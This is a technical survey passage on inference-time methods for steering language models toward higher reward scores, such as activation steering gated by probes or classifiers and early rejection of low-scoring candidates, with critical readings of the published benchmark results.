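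Using the exact KL divergence would solve this for a single token, but an answer has many tokens. Changing one token also changes which texts the model continues from, and therefore the divergence at every later position. Estimating this indirect effect from a few samples gives a noisy gradient. MISVO ignores the effect and computes $F_t$ once, from the first batch, which the unsteered model writes. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for answers of a fixed length, the error in the gradient shrinks with the square of the vectors' size, but they state that this gives no guarantee for large vectors.

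In a test with one random seed, recomputing $F_t$ from steered text didn't help. The version that computed $F_t$ once averaged 9.26, and the two that recomputed it averaged 9.06 and 8.92.

### Score and distance from the reference model

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with other penalties on 100 SHP prompts, using LFM2.5, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. With each method, the model wrote 256 answers per prompt, and the score is that of the best answer.

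| Method | Score | Length of the final vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| MISVO's update with no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | | |
| Penalty on the estimated KL divergence | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

Unexpectedly, MISVO scored higher with the penalty than without it, probably because much of the movement without a penalty is noise, which the penalty damps. The squared-length penalty held the vectors so close to zero that a lower weight might have done better. The table has only one result per penalty, so it can't show which penalty gives the best score at a given distance.

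AISP's high KL divergence partly reflects its settings. When Kanai and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1.0 in tests on Llama-3-8B, the divergence fell from 140.9 to 19.3, while the score barely changed (−2.15 and −2.12). They measured divergence on text from the steered model, whereas Entesari and colleagues used text from the reference model, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Kanai and colleagues' results still show that AISP can reach a high score without a divergence in the hundreds.

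MISVO's divergence of 47.5 is low only by comparison. Best-of-256 can't return any answer more than 256 times as often as its sampler draws it, so its divergence from that sampler is at most $\log 256 = 5.5$. MISVO scored 0.71 points higher than best-of-256, but at the penalty weight of 1 that Entesari and colleagues used, the objective would subtract 47.5 points from MISVO and at most 5.5 from best-of-256, which puts best-of-256 far ahead. This calculation is rough, because MISVO's divergence is for its final vectors and its best answer may come from an earlier batch. It still suggests that MISVO doesn't solve the optimisation problem it starts from, and that its practical value lies in finding high-scoring answers.

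Spread over up to 512 tokens, 47.5 is about 0.09 per token. That is close to the second row of the three-token example, where the penalty is about a quarter too low.

### Results across models and the cost per prompt

The main tests covered 500 SHP prompts and four models, with three random seeds.

| Model | Answers per prompt | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 256 | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
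| Gemma-3-4B | 256 | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,024 | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |

Llama-3-8B is the exception, and MISVO's result there also varied most between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

Entesari and colleagues also tested three of the models on MBPP+, a set of programming problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the score. MISVO passed 73.9% with LFM2.5, compared with 70.3% for best-of-N, and 76.1% with Gemma, compared with 73.9%. They count MISVO as best in six of seven settings overall, but it tied with best-of-N at 73.3% with Llama on MBPP+, so it was ahead in five.

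On SHP, one evaluator with 0.6 billion parameters steered the model, picked the best answer and supplied the reported score. No person or second evaluator compared the answers, so the results show that MISVO finds text this evaluator rates highly, but not that readers would prefer it. The AISP results suggest caution, since a lead of 0.99 points there corresponded to a 55% win rate with GPT-4. MISVO's lead over best-of-N with LFM2.5 is 0.59 points. Its diversity and coherence scores stayed close to those of best-of-N, but they measure only repetition and similarity to the prompt.

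Reporting the best answer so far can also hide oversteering. With LFM2.5, the average score in each batch kept rising under MISVO but fell in AISP's later rounds. AISP's reported score couldn't fall, because the program keeps the best answer from any round.

With 256 answers of up to 512 tokens each, the model may write up to 131,000 tokens per prompt, and with 1,024 answers, up to 524,000. On an H200 graphics processor, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt with LFM2.5 and 167 seconds with Gemma, about twice as long as best-of-256. Its peak memory use was roughly three times that of best-of-256. With Gemma, for example, MISVO used 38.8 gigabytes and best-of-256 used 12.2.

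Best-of-N could therefore write about 512 answers in the time MISVO takes to write 256. If the scores for one prompt followed a normal distribution, doubling the number of answers would raise the best score by about 0.22 standard deviations. That would close the 0.59-point gap with LFM2.5 only if the standard deviation were about 2.7 points. Entesari and colleagues matched the number of answers, not the time, so their tests don't show which method is better for a fixed amount of computing.

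## Deciding when and how strongly to steer

A vector fixed in advance pushes every answer equally hard, including answers that were already good. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the damage in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, using bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic text. They built vectors to steer a model away from bananas, then gave it the opening of a story about an old man with two sons. One vector, made from the difference between average hidden states, caused the model to drop the story and begin describing a programming problem. When the prompt did mention bananas, the model still wrote about them under the same vector at the same strength.

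Whether constant steering helps overall depends on how many answers need it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 answers are bad without steering, and that steering repairs 60% of bad answers and spoils 10% of good ones. Steering every answer repairs 6 and spoils 9, so the number of bad answers rises from 10 to 13. At these rates, constant steering helps only if more than one answer in seven is bad without it. Now suppose a detector switches steering on for 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. Steering then repairs 5.4 answers and spoils 0.45, which leaves about 5 bad answers.

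*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested constant steering on open-ended questions by editing the same preference-related features of the hidden state for every prompt. With Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4o's average rating of the answers to the MT-Bench questions fell from 3.91 to 3.49, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 17.54 to 9.33. Another constant method, which adds one direction estimated from preference pairs, raised the MT-Bench rating to 4.32 and lowered the AlpacaEval score only to 16.94. Constant steering therefore doesn't always do harm, but a developer can't assume it is safe on prompts that didn't need steering.

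### FASB: check each token, then go back

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes FASB, a method that steers only after it detects a problem. FASB works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. Before use, the developer trains a linear probe for each head on questions with answers labelled good or bad. The probe uses the head's output at the last token to estimate the probability that the answer is good. FASB keeps the 24 heads with the most accurate probes and also uses each probe's weights as that head's steering vector, $\theta$.

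While the model writes, the program follows these steps:

1. The model writes a token without steering.
2. The program averages the 24 probes' estimates that the answer is bad. Call this average the deviation, $p$.
3. If $p$ is at or below a threshold $\beta$, the model carries on.
4. If $p$ exceeds $\beta$, the program deletes the last ten tokens and has the model rewrite them, adding $r\theta$ to the output of each selected head.
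5. The program keeps the same $r$ until the end of the answer and makes no further checks.

The first rewrite can happen only once the answer has ten tokens. The strength is

$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha\, p & \text{if } p > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.45 and the multiplier $\alpha$ is 60. If the deviation reaches 0.62 at token 34, the program keeps the first 24 tokens and rewrites the rest with a steering strength of $60 \times 0.62 = 37.2$. If the deviation is 0.40, which is below the threshold, the program adds no steering.

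The strength is proportional to the whole deviation, not to the amount above the threshold. A deviation of 0.46 therefore gives a strength of 27.6, and steering is strong whenever it is applied. A developer who wanted a gradual start could use $\alpha(p - \beta)$ with a larger multiplier.

### What each part of FASB contributes

Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, removing the parts of FASB one at a time. Two fine-tuned language models judged the open-ended answers, and the score in the table is the percentage judged truthful multiplied by the percentage judged informative. The other columns show two measures of multiple-choice accuracy.

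| Version | Open answers | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.56 | 48.71 | 66.58 |
| One strength for every answer that triggers | 82.08 | 42.96 | 62.06 |
| Decision made from the question alone | 72.55 | 41.86 | 59.88 |
| No going back | 62.11 | 35.01 | 53.55 |
| Same strength for all answers | 76.11 | 38.31 | 57.15 |
| No steering | 66.50 | 33.41 | 51.07 |

Going back matters most. Without it, the score for open answers drops by 18 points and ends up below the unsteered model's. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after detecting a problem is too late. This is plausible, because the model has already written a false statement and tends to continue in line with it.

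The claim that late steering is worse than none is less certain. Cheng and colleagues got identical results on open answers when they raised the threshold to 0.8 and then 0.9, as one would expect if neither setting steered any of them. Yet only 84% of those answers counted as informative, compared with 99.5% for the unsteered model in the table, and the combined score was 54.86. A multiplier of 2, which hardly steers, gave a similar 56.72. The unsteered answers in the table may therefore come from a different set-up. Steering without going back would gain seven points if measured against 54.86.

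On multiple choice, adaptive strength scores 4.5 to 5.8 points higher than a single strength for all triggered answers, but on open answers it scores 1.5 points lower. Cheng and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that adaptive strength works, but for a developer who cares about open-ended writing, it slightly favors a single strength.

Deciding when to steer also contributes less than the method's name suggests. With a threshold of zero, the program rewrites every answer as soon as it can, and the score is still 78.16. At a threshold of 0.4, it intervened 407 times, 304 of them within the first ten tokens, where going back means starting over. If these counts cover half of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, as the two-run cross-validation suggests, the program steered nearly every answer. Much of the gain over constant steering may therefore come from the choice of strength.

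Cheng and colleagues also tried a simpler rule of checking the complete answer once and rewriting it from the beginning if it fails. This scored 81.96 on open answers and beat the full method on both multiple-choice measures. Rewriting roughly doubles the number of tokens generated for a failed answer, whereas going back ten tokens adds only ten. The simpler rule is probably better when answers are short and no one is reading them as they appear.

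The multiplier has a narrow useful range. At 60, the judges rated 94% of answers truthful and 86% informative. At 100, they rated 98% truthful but only 19% informative, because the model avoided false statements by saying very little.

FASB's probes measure truthfulness, not preference, so none of these results show that people would prefer the steered answers. A developer could apply the same design to preference by training the probes on preferred and rejected answers, which would make each probe a small preference evaluator. But the probes would still be trained only on the last token of complete answers and then used to score unfinished ones, and the rule would still compare an uncalibrated score with a fixed threshold. A value function calibrated by position would address both problems.

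### False alarms add up over an answer

A detector that looks reliable on single tokens can be unreliable over a whole answer. Suppose it wrongly flags a good answer at 0.1% of checks. If the program checks 200 tokens and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} = 18\%$$

Real checks aren't independent, because the hidden states of neighbouring tokens depend on much of the same text. A deviation that is too high at one token will often be too high at the next, so false alarms cluster and affect fewer answers than they would if the checks were independent. The share of answers with at least one false alarm is between 0.1%, if all 200 checks always agree, and 20%, if no two false alarms fall in the same answer.

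A false alarm in FASB affects much more than the ten rewritten tokens, because the program steers the rest of a good answer at a strength of at least $\alpha\beta$ and never checks whether the steering is still needed.

There are several ways to lower the rate:

- Checking only at segment boundaries helps directly. With 8 independent checks, the same detector raises a false alarm on 0.8% of good answers.
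- Requiring two high readings in a row removes isolated errors, although it does little about errors that cluster, and it delays the response.
- A stricter threshold also works. To keep false alarms to 5% of good answers over 200 independent checks, the rate per check has to be 0.026%.

The most reliable method doesn't assume that the checks are independent. The developer has the reference model answer a set of held-out prompts, keeps the good answers, and records the highest deviation each one reaches at any check. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maximums gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% per answer, regardless of how the checks are correlated. The same records for bad answers show how many the threshold would catch, and how early.

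### Rules that read the prompt

The simplest way to avoid repeated checks is to decide once, before the answer starts, whether to steer. Conditional activation steering (CAST) compares the prompt's hidden state with a condition vector that represents, for example, harmful requests. If their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors, exceeds a threshold, the program adds a separate behaviour vector, such as one that produces refusals. This should work well for the bank-account prompt, since the request itself shows that a refusal is needed.

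Deciding from the prompt works less well when the prompt doesn't reveal how the answer will turn out. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, CAST scored 58.33 on open TruthfulQA answers, below the unsteered model's 66.50. FASB's probes also did worse when given only the question, as the table above shows. Most of their estimates for questions fell between 0.3 and 0.5, so they barely separated easy questions from hard ones. Preference seems closer to this case than to harmful requests, because a model can answer an ordinary cooking question well or badly.

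Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, use a finer rule called MAT-STEER. It gives each attribute, such as helpfulness or lack of bias, its own steering vector $\theta_k$ and its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the token's hidden state $a$:

$$a' = a + \sum_{k} \sigma(w_k a + b_k)\, \theta_k$$

In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the bias gate should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the". The training loss moves the hidden states of bad examples towards those of good ones. It also penalises gates that open on good examples, favours keeping most gates closed, and pushes the vectors for different attributes towards being perpendicular to each other.

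After adding the vectors, the program rescales the result to the original length, which lets the attributes interfere with each other again. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4), the bias vector is (2, 0) with its gate at 0.9, and the helpfulness vector is (0, 2) with its gate at 0.1. Multiplying each vector by its gate and adding both to the hidden state gives (4.8, 4.2), and rescaling that to length 5 gives (3.8, 3.3). The helpfulness coordinate has fallen from 4 to 3.3, even though the helpfulness vector pushed it up and the two vectors are perpendicular.

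During use, MAT-STEER edits only the prompt's tokens, so its gates can't respond to a mistake the model makes later in its answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of five attributes, GPT-4 rated MAT-STEER's answers above those of a constant steering method 72% of the time and above those of a model trained with DPO 63% of the time. An answer won if it had the higher average over all five attributes. These include complexity and verbosity, so the measure rewards longer and more complicated answers, which readers may not want.

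DSPA, a method from Wedgwood and colleagues, uses the prompt to choose which parts of the hidden state to edit. It relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. From preference pairs, the developer builds a table that records, for each prompt feature, which answer features are more common in rejected answers than in preferred ones. For a new prompt, the program looks up the prompt's most frequent features and picks the answer features most strongly associated with rejected answers.

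As the model writes, the program weakens a chosen feature only if it is active at the current token. It subtracts a fixed fraction of the largest active feature's value, stopping at 0. If the fraction is 0.2 and the largest value is 10, the program subtracts 2, so a chosen feature at 3 falls to 1 and one at 1.5 falls to 0.

DSPA raised Gemma-2-2B's MT-Bench rating from 3.91 to 4.39 and its AlpacaEval score from 17.54 to 19.30. With Gemma-2-9B, the MT-Bench rating rose from 4.39 to 5.02 but the AlpacaEval score fell from 21.12 to 20.00, so the two automated judges gave conflicting results on whether the larger model improved. Wedgwood and colleagues inspected the edited features and found that they mostly concern style and the organisation of the text. The method thus seems to have learned from the preference data mainly how a good answer sounds.

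### Scaling the push at every token

DSAS, from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, replaces the on-off decision with a sliding one, and it works with most existing vectors. At each chosen layer, a small classifier reads the current token's hidden state $t$ and returns a number $h(t)$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the state resembles those from unwanted text. The program then mixes the original state with the steered one, $T(t)$:

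$$t' = (1 - h(t))\, t + h(t)\, T(t)$$

This method multiplies the steering vector $u$ by $h(t)$, the classifier's score for token $t$. A token with $h = 0.9$ gets 90% of $u$, and one with $h = 0.05$ gets 5%. The classifier scores every token afresh, so a false alarm at one token has a limited effect on the next. Doubling the overall strength gives the two tokens 180% and 10%, so the developer can steer harder where it is needed while the other tokens still change little.

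The classifier learns from only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. The labels cover whole sentences, so each training example is the average of a sentence's hidden states. Averaging makes the labels more reliable, but at run time the classifier classifies single tokens, whose hidden states vary more than the averages.

To compare methods fairly, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues set each method to the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on a general knowledge test by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A separate classifier measured toxicity as a percentage.

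| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Constant difference vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

DSAS also improved the other two steering methods tested, on all three models. It didn't always beat CAST, whose score of 11.1 on the 7-billion-parameter model was better than DSAS's with either method. Toxicity is often evident in the prompt, which favours a rule based on the prompt. Like FASB, DSAS uses a classifier in place of a preference evaluator, so the results don't show how well it would work with an evaluator.

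A program can also limit its effect by steering at only a few positions in each answer, as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* does. For vectors added at the last layer, this limits the KL divergence, because a token drawn from unaltered probabilities adds nothing to it. At MISVO's rate per token, steering only 20 tokens would give a divergence of about 1.9 instead of 47.5. Vectors added at earlier layers also change the probabilities of later tokens, because attention at those positions uses the altered states.

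### Turning a rating into a strength

The rules so far infer the need for steering from hidden states. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, ask an evaluator directly. The model first writes a complete answer, and GPT-4.1 rates it with a score $S$ of up to 100. A formula turns the rating into an amplification factor:

$$a = 2\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - 100/S}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The program then writes a second answer. At each token it computes the model's probabilities twice, once for the question alone ($P_1$) and once with an added instruction to be, for example, helpful and honest ($P_2$). It exaggerates the difference that the instruction makes:

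$$\log P = \log P_2 + k\,a\,(\log P_2 - \log P_1)$$

Suppose the instruction raises a token's probability from 20% to 40%, with one other token making up the rest, and $k$ is 2.

| Rating of the first answer | Factor $a$ | Token's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 40% |
| 80 | 0.12 | 46% |
| 50 | 0.46 | 62% |
| 25 | 0.91 | 80% |

The published method also lowers the sampling temperature where the two distributions differ most, which would sharpen these probabilities further.

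This method changes the output probabilities, not the hidden states, so it isn't strictly activation steering. Unlike the other rules, though, it converts an evaluator's score into a steering strength. The evaluator scores a finished answer, which avoids the difficulty of scoring fragments, but the score comes too late to change that answer. Even when the first answer gets a perfect rating, the second still follows the instruction, so the method alters the text anyway. An application could return the first answer when its rating is high enough.

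Xia and Deng report average gains of 64% in helpfulness, 30% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness over eight open models, where a gain is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons. GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons and also supplied the ratings used to set the steering strength, so the results partly measure how highly the evaluator used for tuning rates the outputs. Because the baseline is the original model, part of the gain may come from the instruction alone.

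### Steering to a level instead of a maximum

RE-Control keeps raising the predicted score for as many steps as the developer allows. Pre-Control, from Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, aims for a chosen level, $\tau$, and pushes less as the prediction approaches it. Its value function $V$ predicts the finished answer's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and before each token the program moves the hidden state to shrink the squared gap:

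$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\, \nabla \big(V(h) - \tau\big)^2 = h - 2\eta\,\big(V(h) - \tau\big)\,\nabla V(h)$$

The gap $V - \tau$ sets the strength of the push, as the deviation does in FASB. With a target of 0.7 and the same gradient, a prediction of 0.3 produces a push four times as strong as a prediction of 0.6. When the prediction equals the target, the push is zero. For several attributes, the program uses a weighted sum of their squared gaps, so a user can ask for high helpfulness and moderate complexity.

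Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, with scores from an 8-billion-parameter evaluator. They report that the method reached the requested levels more often than the methods they compared it with. Their aim was to reach a requested level, which is different from writing the answer people like best.

The rule also works in reverse: if an answer is heading for 0.9 and the target is 0.7, the program pushes the score down. This is right for formality or length, where a reader can have too much, but for overall quality it makes the answer worse. There, the developer should switch the push off whenever the prediction is above the target, which makes the rule a gate with graded strength. Either way, the value function has to predict the right level as well as the right direction. If its predictions are all 0.2 too low, the program will steer answers that have already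 reached the target.

### Overshoot

A steering strength that scales with the error can still be too high. Suppose the value function is nearly linear around the current state, with a gradient of length $g$. Each Pre-Control step then multiplies the gap by $1 - 2\eta g^2$, where $2\eta g^2$ is the gain. The table starts with a gap of 1. It is only an illustration, because real value functions curve and nobody measured these gains in a model.

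| Step | Gain 0.5 | Gain 1.5 | Gain 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −3.38 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 5.06 |

At a gain of 0.5, the gap between the score and its target closes smoothly. At 1.5, each step overshoots the target, but by less each time. Above 2, each step makes the gap larger. The gain grows with the square of the gradient's length, so a step size that gives a gain of 0.5 on one prompt gives a gain of 2 on another where the gradient is twice as long.

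Delay makes overshoot worse. If each correction responds to the gap from one step earlier, the gap no longer settles at a gain of 1.5. Starting from a steady gap of 1, it goes to −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.6, and the swings keep growing. An evaluator that scores only at segment boundaries introduces this kind of delay, which is a reason to use smaller corrections with it. FASB sets its strength once, so it can't oscillate, but it also can't correct a strength that turns out to be wrong.

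Engineers have standard tools for this problem, and Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply one of them, the PID controller, to steering vectors. Its three terms are proportional, integral and derivative:

$$u_k = c_1 d_k + c_2\,(d_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_{k-1}) + c_3\,(d_k - d_{k-1})$$

Here $d_k$ is the error at step $k$, $u_k$ is the correction, and the constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ set the weight of each term. The first term responds to the current error, as in the table. Used alone, it leaves some error if something keeps disturbing the system. For example, if every step adds 0.1 to the error and the gain is 0.5, the error settles at $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, where each correction only cancels the new disturbance. The second term adds up past errors and keeps increasing the correction until the remaining error is gone, but the sum can carry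 the system past the target. The third term reduces this overshoot by resisting rapid changes.

The feedback loop runs over the layers of the network, not over the tokens of an answer, so the word "feedback" in the title is misleading for anyone who wants to steer by a score. Step $k$ is layer $k$, and the error is the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of training prompts, such as toxic and non-toxic ones. In the sequential version, the developer steers the earlier layers before measuring the error at the next, so each vector reflects the effects of those before it. The developer computes all the vectors in advance. During writing, the program adds them to every answer without an evaluator reading the text.

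The method appears to make better fixed vectors. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the full controller brought the part of the error along its original direction close to zero with little overshoot, while with the first term alone it levelled off above zero. The full method reduced the share of toxic completions from 4.2% to 0.5% with Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% with Llama-3-8B. With only the first term, the shares fell to 0.7% and 1.2%. The differences in toxicity between the two versions are no larger than the reported variation over ten runs.

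The same three terms could control a loop over tokens, with the shortfall in the predicted score as the error signal. The stability proofs for layers wouldn't apply to this loop, because it would have the delay described above and rely on an evaluator whose errors change with position.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Low accuracy on examples that a detector wasn't trained on is an early warning that it may not be able to tell when to steer. In the banana test, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered only the layers where the classifier was more than 75% accurate. A classifier that has learned nothing returns about 0.5 for every token, so DSAS applies half the chosen strength everywhere, which amounts to constant steering. FASB selects heads by accuracy for the same reason. Neither method needs much data. DSAS uses 32 sentences of each kind, and with 496 examples FASB already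 scored higher than the unsteered model.

Detecting a bad answer accurately doesn't guarantee that steering can improve it. A coordinate of the hidden state can indicate that an answer is bad even if later layers ignore that coordinate, and pushing on it would then change nothing. For this reason, DSPA separates detection from steering. It reads the prompt in an early or middle layer and edits the answer in a late one, because earlier work found that late features have more influence on what the model writes. FASB uses the same weights for both, which saves training but assumes that pushing along the direction that detects a problem will also fix it.

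A developer can test directly whether to steer, and how strongly, with a small trial. The model answers a set of reserved prompts without steering and at several steering strengths, and a held-out evaluator compares each steered answer with the unsteered one. Sorting these pairs by whether the unsteered answer was good or bad gives the repair rate and the spoil rate from the example at the start. If no strength repairs many bad answers, the vector gives too little control, and a better detector won't help. If the repair and spoil rates are both high, a detector is worth building, and the share of bad answers determines how many false alarms the application can tolerate.

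## Early exit: stopping an answer or a computation by its score

When steering can't repair a bad answer, the program can abandon it and use the computation for other candidates. Sun and colleagues' Speculative Rejection applies this idea to best-of-N. It starts many more candidates than the hardware could finish and drops the lowest-scoring ones during generation.

### Speculative Rejection

Memory determines when the program drops candidates. For every token, the model stores vectors called keys and values at each layer, because later tokens need them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the total length of all the candidates. The method works as follows:

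1. The program chooses the initial number of candidates from the available memory and the length of the prompt.
2. The model writes all of them in parallel until memory is nearly full.
3. The evaluator scores each candidate as it stands, and the program drops a fixed fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest scores.
4. The survivors continue until memory fills up again, and step 3 repeats.
5. Once the remaining candidates have ended, the program returns the complete answer with the highest score.

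The cut-off is relative to the other candidates for the same prompt, so it needs no calibration between prompts. But a finished answer is ranked by its final score, while unfinished answers are ranked by partial scores. A short complete answer that scored 4 would outrank the bank-account refusal when it was partway through and scored 2.92, even though the refusal finished at 8.19.

Suppose the model starts 64 candidates of 512 tokens each, and the program halves their number at tokens 64, 128 and 256.

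| Position in the answer | Candidates | Tokens written | Tokens in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 64 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 65–128 | 32 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| 129–256 | 16 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| 257–512 | 8 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

The model writes 10,240 tokens instead of the 32,768 that best-of-64 would need. Apart from the prompt, memory never holds more than 4,096 tokens, the length of eight complete answers. Halving the candidates each time memory fills up produces this schedule. The waiting time hardly changes, because each remaining candidate still has to write its 512 tokens one after another.

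### What a wrong cut costs

The saving depends on how well partial scores predict final ones. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, so are the differences between two candidates' partial scores and between their final scores. The partial ranking of two candidates then agrees with the final one with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.6, the rankings agree 70% of the time, and at 0.9 they agree 86% of the time.

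These error rates are less harmful than they sound, because the best answer only has to rank in the top half at each cut. With 64 independent candidates and a correlation of 0.6 at the first cut, the best answer survives that cut about 95% of the time. Going straight from 64 candidates to 8 at the same point would save another 2,560 tokens, but the best answer would survive only about 62% of the time, so it is safer to halve the candidates in several steps.

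Best-of-20 is a fair comparison because it also uses 10,240 tokens. The best of 20 normally distributed scores averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 averages 2.34. The halving schedule therefore beats best-of-20 if its wrong cuts lower its average best score by less than the difference of 0.47. If partial scores carried no information, the eight survivors would be a random selection and the best of them would average only 1.42, so it would be better to write 20 answers and score them at the end.

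The calculation treats errors as random, but the program systematically drops answers that begin badly and end well, such as a story with a slow opening, an explanation that works through a common mistake before correcting it, or a solution that starts with a clumsy restatement of the question. Starting more candidates doesn't protect these answers, because the program drops them for the same reason each time. The loss doesn't show up in the final scores, because rejected answers never receive one. A developer can measure it by letting a random sample of rejected answers finish.

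### Measured savings

Sun and colleagues tested Speculative Rejection on 100 random prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions. One H100 graphics processor could complete 120 answers in parallel. With Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, Speculative Rejection reached a score on one processor that best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 processors to match. The gain was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct because its answers were shorter, which left time for fewer cuts.

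The timings probably favour the new method, because it ran on purpose-built software while best-of-N used a general library function. Sun and colleagues give no error bars and no theorem about how often the method loses the best answer. They note that the correlation between partial and final scores probably varies by prompt, and suggest adapting $\alpha$ to it.

GPT-4-Turbo also compared the answers with those of best-of-120, using a different evaluator for the selection. The table shows the win rates in percent.

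| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 50.5 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Speculative Rejection | 69.4 | 73.6 | 55.5 |

The 14-point lead with Llama-3-8B is odd for a method designed to imitate best-of-N with a large $N$. Best-of-N stopped improving with that model after 480 answers, so a higher score no longer made the judge much more likely to prefer an answer. Selecting on partial text may favour answers that are good from the first sentence, and GPT-4-Turbo may rate those highly, but nobody tested this. If the win rates rest on the same 100 prompts, each has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

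### Rejecting a reasoning step before it is complete

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a search over reasoning steps. In the ordinary search, the language model writes $N$ candidates for the next step and a process reward model scores them. The program keeps the best quarter, and the language model writes four continuations of each. With early rejection, the reward model scores each candidate after its first $\tau$ tokens, and the language model completes only the best quarter.

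Unlike Sun and colleagues, they offer a theoretical guarantee. The probability of dropping the best candidate is at most

$$(N-1)\, e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected partial score and any other candidate's, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. With 64 candidates and a gap of four times the noise, the bound is above 1 and therefore says nothing. With a gap of five times the noise, it is 12%. Among 64 candidates, the closest rival will rarely be that far behind. The bound is also pessimistic, since it counts any rival that overtakes the best candidate as a failure, although the best quarter survives.

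A bigger problem is that the proof assumes the expected partial scores have the same order as the expected final scores, which rules out candidates that begin badly and end well. Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reject the best candidate in creative writing or in programming tasks that involve backtracking.

They also offer a simple model of the correlation. If every token adds an independent amount to the score, the correlation between the score after $\tau$ tokens and the score after all $L$ tokens is

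$$\rho = \sqrt{\tau/L}$$

Under this model, a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the text. In the halving schedule, the correlations at the three cuts would be 0.35, 0.50 and 0.71, and the first cut alone would discard the eventual winner about 19% of the time.

Cheshmi and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.78 after 32 tokens and more than 0.9 after 64. They say a correlation of 0.78 leaves around 20% of candidates in the wrong order, which is close to the 21% that the arcsine formula gives for pairs. These figures are for single reasoning steps. By their formula, a correlation of 0.78 after 32 tokens implies a step of only about 53 tokens, so the evaluator had already read most of it. A preference evaluator is unlikely to be as accurate when it has read only the first 32 tokens of a long answer.

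The tests used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. The table shows some of the SAT-MATH results with a 7-billion-parameter evaluator. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then computation in units of $10^{18}$ operations.

| Model and candidates | Complete steps | Cut at 32 tokens | Cut at 64 | Cut at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4 | 37.1 / 1.32 | 30.8 / 0.24 | 32.6 / 0.24 | 34.6 / 0.21 |
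| Llama, 64 | 43.1 / 80.3 | 42.1 / 55.9 | 42.8 / 49.6 | 40.6 / 45.9 |
| Qwen, 4 | 37.9 / 2.42 | 41.5 / 0.86 | 45.7 / 0.53 | 47.1 / 0.49 |
| Qwen, 64 | 51.4 / 190.3 | 50.2 / 106.7 | 53.5 / 100.6 | 56.8 / 80.0 |

The abstract claims savings of 1.4 to 9 times without degrading performance, but Llama lost accuracy on SAT-MATH in all 30 combinations of evaluator, number of candidates and cut-off point. The losses were largest with four candidates, where the program has to choose which one to keep based on a fragment of each. Qwen's accuracy rose in 28 of its 30 combinations.

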